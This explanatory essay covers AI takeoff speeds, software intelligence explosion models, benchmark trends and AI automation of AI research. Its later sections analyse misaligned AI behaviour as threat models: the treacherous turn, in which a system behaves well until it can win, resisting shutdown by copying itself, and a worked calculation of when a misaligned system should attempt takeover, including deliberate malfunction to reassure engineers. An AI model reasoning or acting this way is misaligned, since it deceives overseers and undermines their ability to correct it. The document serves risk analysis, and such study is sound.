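The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and l measures how well researchers work in parallel. If l is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but l is lower if they duplicate one another's work. In Bostrom's terms, E^l is the optimisation power and A^(b−1) is the recalcitrance.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. Putting A in place of E gives

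dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b+l)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate ∝ A^(l−b)

The growth rate rises with A if l is greater than b. The ratio r = l/b is roughly how many times software doubles each time research effort doubles. Growth accelerates when r is above 1, stays exponential when r equals 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

Each doubling takes 2^(b−l) times as long as the last. Take b = 1 and a first doubling of three months:

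| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First 32-fold gain | First 1,000-fold gain | All later doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 months | 61 months | Never finish |
| 1.0 | The same | 15 months | 30 months | Never finish |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 12 months | 17 months | Finish by about month 23 |

The last figure is the sum of a geometric series, 3 ÷ (1 − 0.87), calculated before rounding. It depends on b as well as r. Eth and Davidson in effect set l = 1 instead of b = 1, which gives a total of about 27 months when r = 1.2. Whether growth accelerates depends on r, and how sharply it does so depends on b and l.

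No real system could complete an infinite number of doublings. Signals take time to cross a chip, which limits how quickly any improvement can take effect. A fixed set of chips can also run only a finite, though enormous, number of different programs, and one of those must be the best. As software approaches that limit, r has to fall. The explosion ends when r drops below 1, and r later reaches zero once research can't improve the software any further.

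A "doubling" here means any improvement that helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would, not that AI becomes twice as intelligent.

Over the first year, the starting pace can matter more than r. In the table, the first 32-fold gain takes 12 months at r = 1.2 and 20 months at r = 0.8, a modest difference given that progress accelerates in the first case and slows in the second. Eth and Davidson give an example where r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about thirtyfold in under a year. They compare this, very roughly, to the pace of AI progress in 2025, including the gains from better chips and bigger budgets. However, the progress in their example would start from systems that could already do AI research.

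Eth and Davidson expect a quick start because companies with enough chips to train automated researchers could run far more of them than there are leading human researchers. They guess that this would cut the time software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two.

### What is r?

We can estimate r before AI does all the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson collect estimates from several fields, most of them by the research group Epoch.

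| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, and its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch measured research effort there by counting the researchers who published papers, which ignores how good they were. It also measured the cost of training a system, whereas the toy example depends on the cost of running one. The estimate in the last row is cruder still. It is a typical 28% yearly gain in efficiency divided by roughly 7% yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees.

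These figures leave out improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning a model or giving it tools, which combine with the gains from better training algorithms. They also leave out advances that let AI do new things without reducing the computing power it needs. Eth and Davidson think each of these might double r, and their best guess is 1 to 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power and a software explosion would have a fixed amount.

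That last adjustment halves the estimate based on judgement, not measurement, and a range that lay above the dividing line now straddles it. Eth and Davidson were reluctant to give a number, but they put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at somewhere between 30% and 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and people don't step in to prevent it. Their probability range seems about right, since nothing in the table could justify confidence either way.

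How far an explosion would go is even less certain, because it depends on where the limits are. Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran simulations over a range of assumptions in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They estimated the limits by interviewing people about how far AI could exceed the efficiency of the human brain, then asking others to review the answers. Davidson calls these estimates especially speculative. Replying to a comment on the paper, he accepted that the range should be much wider, which would put more probability on very large explosions.

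### The dispute over bottlenecks

AI research requires both computing power to run experiments and people or AI systems to design them. If chips are the scarce input, a million extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Suppose instead that effort, E, depends equally on the number of researchers, N, and the computing power for experiments, C, so that E = √(N × C). With C fixed, quadrupling the number of researchers only doubles effort, so growth accelerates only if r, measured as before, is above 2. If researchers and computing power are even harder to substitute for each other, adding researchers eventually stops increasing effort.

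Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given size. In effect, C then grows along with A, and the condition is again that r exceeds 1.

The argument therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be. If small experiments stay informative, every gain in efficiency lets researchers run more useful ones. But if researchers have to test ideas on systems close to the best available, the size of each experiment grows as fast as efficiency improves, and the number they can run stays the same. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this possibility, noting that someone trying to improve a "GPT-12" might learn little from experiments on a system the size of GPT-3.

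There is some evidence that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But it was predicting how a known method would behave at a larger scale, which is easier than finding out which of a hundred new methods will work at that scale.

Abundant AI researchers could also waste less computing power. They could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop a run as soon as the result is clear, and put more effort into methods that need little computing power. But some of these savings are limited. Removing every bug would save only the computing power that bugs now waste, so it would speed up progress once but not keep accelerating it.

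Training time is another constraint. Training one of the most powerful systems can take months, and adding researchers can't speed up a run that has already started. If each generation of AI could build only a somewhat better one, and each needed a long training run, capability would grow only as fast as those runs finished.

But training runs could get shorter. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can finish a run in a third of the time and still do the equivalent of ten times as much training. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last. The total would then stay under 20 months, however many runs there were. If each took 75% as long as the last, the total would stay under eight months. Davidson used a separate toy model to estimate that getting from full automation of AI research to strongly superhuman AI would take between one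 and three times as long with retraining as without it.

Any gain a company uses to shorten training runs can't also go into better systems, so an explosion requires r to stay above 1 after accounting for the gains used to save time, which it might not. Fixed delays could prevent a mathematical explosion and still allow a very fast year. If every doubling needed a new run and no run could take less than a month, software could still double 12 times a year, a 4,000-fold gain.

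Diminishing returns are already part of r, so the objection has to be that they will get worse. They might, because past researchers kept getting more powerful computers, and each increase let them try algorithms that nobody could have used before. They may have been finding the easy improvements at each new scale. With the chips fixed, they would no longer get new easy improvements this way, and r could fall well below its historical value.

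Eth and Davidson reply that the limits are probably a long way off. Humans were the first species on Earth able to do science, and there is no reason to suppose they are close to the most capable minds possible. A human brain performs perhaps 10²⁴ operations between birth and productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs in early 2025 used nearly 10²⁶. If that estimate for the brain is anywhere near right, AI could learn much more efficiently. This is a good argument that large improvements exist, but a weaker one that they will be easy to find, which is what r depends on.

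People could also deliberately slow the process. Eth and Davidson compare this to the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments tightened restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as infections fell, which in many countries kept the spread close to steady for long periods. A similar response to AI might hold growth near r = 1, a value that would otherwise be an unlikely coincidence. But AI progress is harder for governments to track than infections were, because a company can double the efficiency of its software without anyone outside noticing.

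## What does the record show about jumps in capability?

Everyone in the takeoff debate appeals to the record of technological progress, which is public, unlike most of what happens inside AI companies. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI by guests on a popular podcast. Guests with opposite views of the existential risk disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence indefinitely, agree on the present state of the technology but not on how fast its capabilities will grow.

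### Past technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for jumps in the history of technologies, from pyramids to superconductors. It measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a technology has been gaining 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If a new invention takes it to 800 units, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The investigation called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the new point clearly fell outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

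A study of 38 trends found 88 discontinuities, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Only 14 of these were both large and robust. Ten events produced all 14, including the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nuclear weapons. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust discontinuity.

The share for technologies in general is probably much lower, because the researchers sought out trends with jumps. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that its sample is likely to be heavily skewed towards large discontinuities. A separate count in *a prior for technological discontinuities* found 12 "big" discontinuities among 50 technologies. If closer study confirmed a third of those, the share would be 4 in 50, or 8%.

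The size of a jump also depends on which trend we compare it with. The SS Great Eastern, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against exponential growth in the size of warships, it came about 400 years early. But Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that warship size had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. The hyperbola implied ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s, but it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the Great Eastern. The equations for an intelligence explosion produce the same kind of curve, and a trend can fit such a curve well until it meets a new limit, as happened with ships.

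Steady progress can also produce a jump when a technology crosses a threshold. Passenger liners held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, when two pilots flew across without stopping at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, in 1903, could already match the speed of the liners of 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes' speed and range both improved over the next 16 years, but none of that progress showed up in the Atlantic record until one could fly the whole distance.

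Grace gives a similar account of the intercontinental missile. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross an ocean, far faster than any plane of the time, so the speed record was bound to jump as soon as a missile had the range. Someone could have predicted this by following the speed of rockets, but not by following the record alone.

Nuclear weapons are the better precedent for a jump that nobody could have predicted from a trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, pound for pound, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They relied on newly discovered physics and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. However, AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

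In AI itself, AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, either in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 or with AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. This is weaker evidence for gradual progress than it sounds, because a jump far below the ten-year threshold can still change the whole field, as AlexNet did. In the main annual competition, the best error rate had fallen by about two percentage points in the year before AlexNet, which then cut it from about 26% to about 16%, or roughly four years of progress in one.

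The threshold for what counts as a jump suits ships and bridges, but it is too high for AI, where a year's progress changes what the technology can do. A jump equal to two years of progress in AI could be very dangerous.

Grace had earlier collected arguments for expecting a jump near human-level AI in particular. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), she wrote that she found none of them very compelling. She added that she was probably missing something, because many people who had thought about the question gave a jump substantial probability.

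Many of those arguments draw on human evolution, as Yudkowsky's comparison of human and chimpanzee brains does. Christiano objects to that comparison, and the timing of human progress also fits poorly with a sudden jump. Modern humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and spent more than 95% of that time without farming. Designing spacecraft required knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations as well as a human brain.

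AI systems already learn from much of what people have written, so they might skip that wait. Or they might already have gained most of the benefit, leaving less room for a sudden leap. Evolution shows that a modest change in one quantity can eventually have enormous effects on another, but it is a single case, and we have no way to convert its timescale into one for AI.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, started a similar dispute about language models. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, got almost no short arithmetic problems right, but accuracy rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Wei and colleagues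 found the same pattern on dozens of tasks.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric often creates the jump. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved smoothly as the models grew.

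Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step succeeds with the same probability, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing the task is then that probability raised to the 50th power.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the 50-step task | Longest task with even odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 98% | 36% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
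| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

A seemingly modest improvement on each step, from 90% to 99%, takes the system from failing almost every time to succeeding more often than not. Real systems can notice and repair some of their mistakes, so their success rates would be higher than these.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sharp rise in test scores doesn't require any sudden change inside the model. But some tasks are all or nothing. If an AI agent needed 50 steps to break into a power company's network, and any mistake would raise the alarm, the company would care about the middle column of the table. A forecaster can use the smooth measure if they know the steps and how often the agent gets each one right, but in 2022 researchers usually worked this out after the jump.

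### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The sharpest recent jump came on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised April 2026) reported a best AI score of 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported 30% for that model, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

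The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows less dramatic gains. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model a score of 167.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Upper limit |
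|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | None fixed |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 100% |
| METR's time horizon | 214 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) | Unreliable above 16 hours |

The two records are compatible. If scores on a benchmark follow an S-shaped curve, steady improvement in AI systems raises them very slowly at first, then quickly, then very slowly again as they near 100%. AI systems may have been on the steep part of the curve for ARC-AGI-3. The leap could also reflect a real advance in learning unfamiliar games, or training aimed at this kind of test, and we can't tell which from three scores.

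Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark, but it scored 99.9% the same day when the foundation let it use features that OpenAI had designed to manage its working memory. The model was the same in both set-ups, so comparing the higher score with the earlier scores would make the jump in capability look even larger, by 37 points.

Epoch found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. The 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra took 13 months, which is nearly the same rate. AI Impacts found similar accelerations elsewhere. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the discoveries of the late 1980s and by 5.7 kelvin a year after them. An acceleration like this has less immediate effect than a jump would, but it can matter more within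 a few years.

At 15 points a year, a ten-year discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard would be a rise of 150 points at once. That is over three times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, so its absence is little reassurance. An index that averages many tests also dilutes a leap in any one of them, and a single dangerous ability may be enough to cause a loss of control. The practical effect of a point can also vary, since the ten points that take a system past the level of a good human researcher could change far more than the previous ten.

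METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a more concrete unit called the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. METR later corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), which lowered recent values by up to 20%.

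The 50-step example suggests why horizons might grow exponentially without any jump. When a system's error rate per step halves, the length of task it has even odds of completing roughly doubles. A system that halved its error rate every four months would roughly double its horizon every four months.

METR can no longer reliably measure the time horizons of the most capable systems. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least" 16 hours. METR's tasks could not reliably distinguish a later system with a horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 200. So the horizons can't show whether capability has jumped since the spring of 2026, when AI began to take over much more of the work of AI research.

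### How much AI contributes to AI research

Most of the evidence on the use of AI to build AI comes from AI companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's staff wrote their own code until 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and that from 2025 coding agents could write and edit whole files.

| Measure | Change | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of the code Anthropic approves | From low single digits to over 80%, January 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic |
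| Share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision | From 1% to 26%, March to August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Roughly 8 times as many lines, 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of OpenAI's research computing power that goes to running AI for internal coding | 100 times as large, over six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |

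*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites the first two rows as signs that AI is rapidly automating AI research. Its 22 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. According to GovAI's summary of the paper, OpenAI also reports that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

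All these figures have limitations. Lines of code measure activity, and a company can produce eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. OpenAI has not said how much computing power its share started from. The rise from 1% to 26% is the most striking, but the percentages count work that passes a fixed level of independence, so a small improvement in reliability could move many tasks past that level at once, as in the 50-step example. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

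Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish within hours or days.

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a 2026 METR survey put their own gain at between 1.4 and 2 times. In an earlier METR trial (Becker et al., 2025), AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, even though the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. The tools have improved greatly since then, but this mistake is a reason to give surveys less weight.

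Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how large the contribution would have to be. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and chips. It happens when

return to research × research gain per ECI point × ECI points per unit of efficiency > 1.

The return to research is the ratio r from the growth equations, counting computing power as part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the inputs to research have each been growing about threefold a year. For the last term, they estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by about 2.7 adds 6.5 ECI points. Each extra ECI point would then have to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

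They roughly estimate the actual productivity gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and they attribute the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported to that increase. A 9% gain compounded 16 times is about fourfold. At 15% per point, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold.

The comparison suggests that AI progress isn't yet speeding itself up enough to reach the threshold, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the total gain were 1.4 to 2 times, as in METR's survey, each point would be worth only 2% to 4%. But an average can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would be worth 19%, well over the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably increasing, though they also think the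 fourfold figure is very likely too high and point out that human labour is only one part of research.

The threshold is also uncertain. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With those values, the required gain would fall from 15% to between 8% and 13%, and 9% might be enough. Using them here is crude because they treat research effort as labour alone, but it shows that the choice of r could determine whether the threshold has already been reached.

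In a METR (2026) note on the paper, two of its co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues also judge that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so the two papers aren't independent confirmation.

Chan and colleagues also estimate that after full automation, AI progress would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half, if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back. They call the evidence preliminary and say nobody has good data on whether hard-to-automate tasks or shortages of computing power would prevent this.

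Acceleration could also begin and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of research much more than others, which could cause what they call "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts what one of them needs by a factor of 100. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency not quite doubles. Almost any further gain has to come from the other process. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

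Acceleration might stay within a narrow range of abilities. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, which includes programming and much of mathematics. Systems could improve quickly at designing algorithms but slowly at work that needs judgement or physical experiments. That might still be enough for a loss of control, because systems can also practise breaking into computers and check the results at machine speed.

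An index of capability might not show any of this right away. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares feedback in AI research to the spread of a disease, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. In that model, improvements can begin to amplify one another before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be fast without this amplification. The steady ECI is therefore good evidence that no explosion was far advanced by September 2026, but it does little to rule out one that had only just begun.

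### What experts expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run several surveys asking researchers who publish at leading AI conferences about an intelligence explosion. One question presents the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In the 2023 survey, slightly more than half of those asked gave this argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct (Katja Grace et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

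Researchers gave a more cautious answer to a differently worded question. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that progress would become about ten times faster within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance that this would happen within thirty years. Most of these researchers evidently took the feedback loop seriously but expected it to take more than two years. They have no special record as forecasters, and they answered before AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies.

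In 2025, METR asked a small group of experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. That would automate AI development but might not speed it up.

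The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has moved towards an early date for an intelligence explosion. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists its November 2026 update under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Christiano has also become more worried. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He could still believe in gradual takeoff, since gradual progress can be fast.

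## Does gradual progress in AI make failure gradual?

AI could improve gradually and still fail suddenly. People who expect a slow takeoff often expect a slow failure as well, with AI failures getting a little worse every year as systems improve, and serious trouble becoming visible while people can still deal with it. This assumes that harm rises roughly in step with capability. It often does in ordinary accidents. For example, a slightly faster delivery robot causes slightly worse injuries when it hits someone. But a takeover is a contest, and a system that could almost win one may do no harm at all if it sees no point in trying yet.

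### The treacherous turn

Bostrom's "treacherous turn", the switch from good behaviour to open hostility, is the best-known reason to doubt that failures would grow step by step. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an online excerpt from *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires on civilians. Engineers respond to such accidents by making the systems smarter, and accidents become rarer. After years of this, people conclude from the statistics that smarter AI is safer AI. Then a research group tests a much more general system in a closed environment. It behaves better with each improvement, so the group releases it, and it attacks once it is strong enough.

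Bostrom writes that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". The people in the story were right that smarter had meant safer for every system they had built so far, but they wrongly assumed the trend would continue after good behaviour stopped being the system's best way to achieve its goals.

More tests of the same kind wouldn't correct that mistake. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 60% chance that a system is safe, a 30% chance that it is unsafe and would fail a test, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe but would pass every test. If it passes a test, the second possibility is ruled out, and the chance that it is safe rises to 60 ÷ 70, or about 86%. A thousand more passes leave it at 86%. Good behaviour is evidence of safety, but only another kind of evidence, such as an examination of the system's internal workings, could make the researchers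 more confident than that.

An AI system can make a treacherous turn without planning it. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first the only way to do this is to be helpful, pleasant and profitable. Later the system becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. Before then it has no hostile intention, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't reveal one.

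### A smooth rise can cross a threshold

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI to the evolution of primates. Our ancestors did not get a tenth of the way to the moon when they were a tenth of the way to becoming human, and an AI system partway to superintelligence would likewise not destroy a proportional share of the planet.

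Chess ratings show how this could happen without any jump in capability. In the Elo system, a player's chance of beating an opponent depends on the difference between their ratings, d:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose an AI system starts 800 Elo points below everyone who would oppose it and gains 400 points a year. Its chance of winning starts at 1% and rises to 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% over the next four years. The rating rises by the same amount every year, but the chance of winning rises by 8 percentage points in the first year and by 41 in each of the next two.

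How quickly this happens still depends on the speed of takeoff. At 400 points a year, the system's chance of success rises from 9% to 91% in two years, and at 100 points a year it takes eight. The rating is also relative, so the gap never closes if people use AI to improve their own defences just as quickly.

The Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* distinguishes an AI system's ability to take things by force from its ability to resist being shut down or changed. The ability to resist might come much earlier. A system that had copied itself onto thousands of unmonitored computers could be impossible to switch off long before it could defeat an army. People would then have lost control of it, possibly without anyone being harmed.

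### Getting ahead in a slow takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one system could open up a large gap even in a slow takeoff, where rivals would be expected to stay close behind the leader. He started from Christiano's view that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. In naval warfare, for example, a single ship of a new type could sometimes beat an entire fleet of the old type. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. The leading project could use everyone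 else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret, and spies might not help its rivals enough. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with a lead measured in time. A project with 100 secret discoveries is a year ahead of rivals that make 100 discoveries a year. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rivals need only about five weeks to catch up.

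If discoveries come ten times as fast, a three-year lead amounts to 3,000 discoveries, the same as a 30-year lead at the old pace. So if AI speeds everyone up equally, getting far enough ahead to conquer the world is as hard as it was during the Industrial Revolution, when nobody managed it.

But AI might not speed everything up equally. Leaks and spying depend largely on people, who won't become ten times faster, so a company might keep its secrets for long enough. One company might do 30% of the research that matters, which Kokotajlo's review suggests would probably be enough. A company also doesn't have to win a war against a government if it can gain control of it through lobbying and political campaigns. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. By the time of the review, Kokotajlo thought the most plausible route to disaster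 was something like Christiano's cascade of failing systems.

A lead of this kind would build up over years, but outsiders might see little of it. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" as their research accelerated. The rest of the world might not learn how far ahead the top company was until that company, or an AI system that had taken control of it, used its advantage.

### Act now or wait

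A system that wants to take over has to choose when to try. Let p₁ be its chance of success now, p₂ its chance at some later date, and s the probability that it survives until then without anyone replacing it or correcting its goals. It does better to act now if

p₁ > s × p₂.

Suppose an AI system would have a 5% chance of seizing control if it tried now and a 40% chance if it tried next year. If it has a 50% chance of surviving the year without being replaced or corrected, waiting gives it a 20% chance of success, so it waits. If it has only a 10% chance of surviving, waiting gives it a 4% chance of success, so it acts now. The two options are equal when its chance of surviving is 12.5%, which corresponds to a 16% risk of replacement or correction each month.

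Frequent replacement therefore favours early attempts. Most of these would fail (19 out of 20, if each had a 5% chance of success), though some might do a lot of damage first.

The chess example shows how much the timing can change:

| Year | Chance that a takeover succeeds | The system waits another year if its chance of surviving that year is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 9% | 18% |
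| 2 | 50% | 55% |
| 3 | 91% | 92% |

A system with a 10% chance of surviving each year acts at once and almost certainly fails. If the chance is 50%, it waits until year 2 and then has a 50% chance of success. If the chance is 90%, it behaves well for three years and then makes an attempt that will probably succeed. A company that rarely changes its systems would therefore go the longest without trouble and then face the most dangerous failure.

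A system gains less by waiting when progress is slower. At 400 points a year, a system with a 9% chance of success now would have a 50% chance a year later, so it would wait if its chance of surviving the year were above 18%. At 100 points a year, its chance of success would rise to only 15%, so it would wait only if its chance of surviving were above 60%. This is a good reason to think that slow progress would bring more early, failed attempts.

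The calculation makes several assumptions, and each could be wrong:

- **Equal payoffs.** It assumes that success is worth as much next year as it is today. An impatient system would act earlier.
- **No cost of failing.** It assumes that a failed attempt is no worse for the system than quiet replacement. Suppose instead that success is worth 100 and a failed attempt costs 10. In the example with a 10% chance of survival, acting now is worth 5 − 9.5 = −4.5, while waiting is worth 10% of (40 − 6), or 3.4. The system now waits, even though it will probably be gone before it gets the chance to act.
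- **Stable goals.** It assumes that the system will want the same thing next year. If its goals might drift, it has less reason to leave the job to its future self.
- **Accurate self-knowledge.** It assumes that the system knows its chances. If it has a 5% chance but believes it has 30%, it acts now even when it has a 50% chance of surviving the year, because 30% is more than 20%.

Replacement also has less effect if the new system has the same goal as the old one. Bostrom points out that an AI system might not mind being shut down if its makers will give its successor a similar goal. It might even malfunction on purpose, in a way that falsely reassures the engineers and makes them trust the next system more. In the formula, s would then be the probability that any system with the same goal survives, which could be close to 100% however often the company replaces its models. So replacement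 brings failures forward only if it produces systems with different goals, or if each system cares about its own survival.

### Should we expect warning shots?

A slow takeoff would probably put many AI systems into use at once, with different abilities and different chances of remaining in use through the year. The more systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge its position and act too soon. If each of 1,000 systems independently had a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that none of them would is about 1 in 23,000.

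But copies of the same model may all make the same judgement. If the 1,000 systems were identical copies in similar situations, the chance of a year without any early attempt could be as high as 99%. That chance depends on how many independent judgements there are, and a few companies' models might account for most of the systems in use.

Warnings could also come from systems that aren't trying to take over. A badly designed agent can cause a serious accident, and a gradual takeoff leaves more time for such accidents before any system is able to take over.

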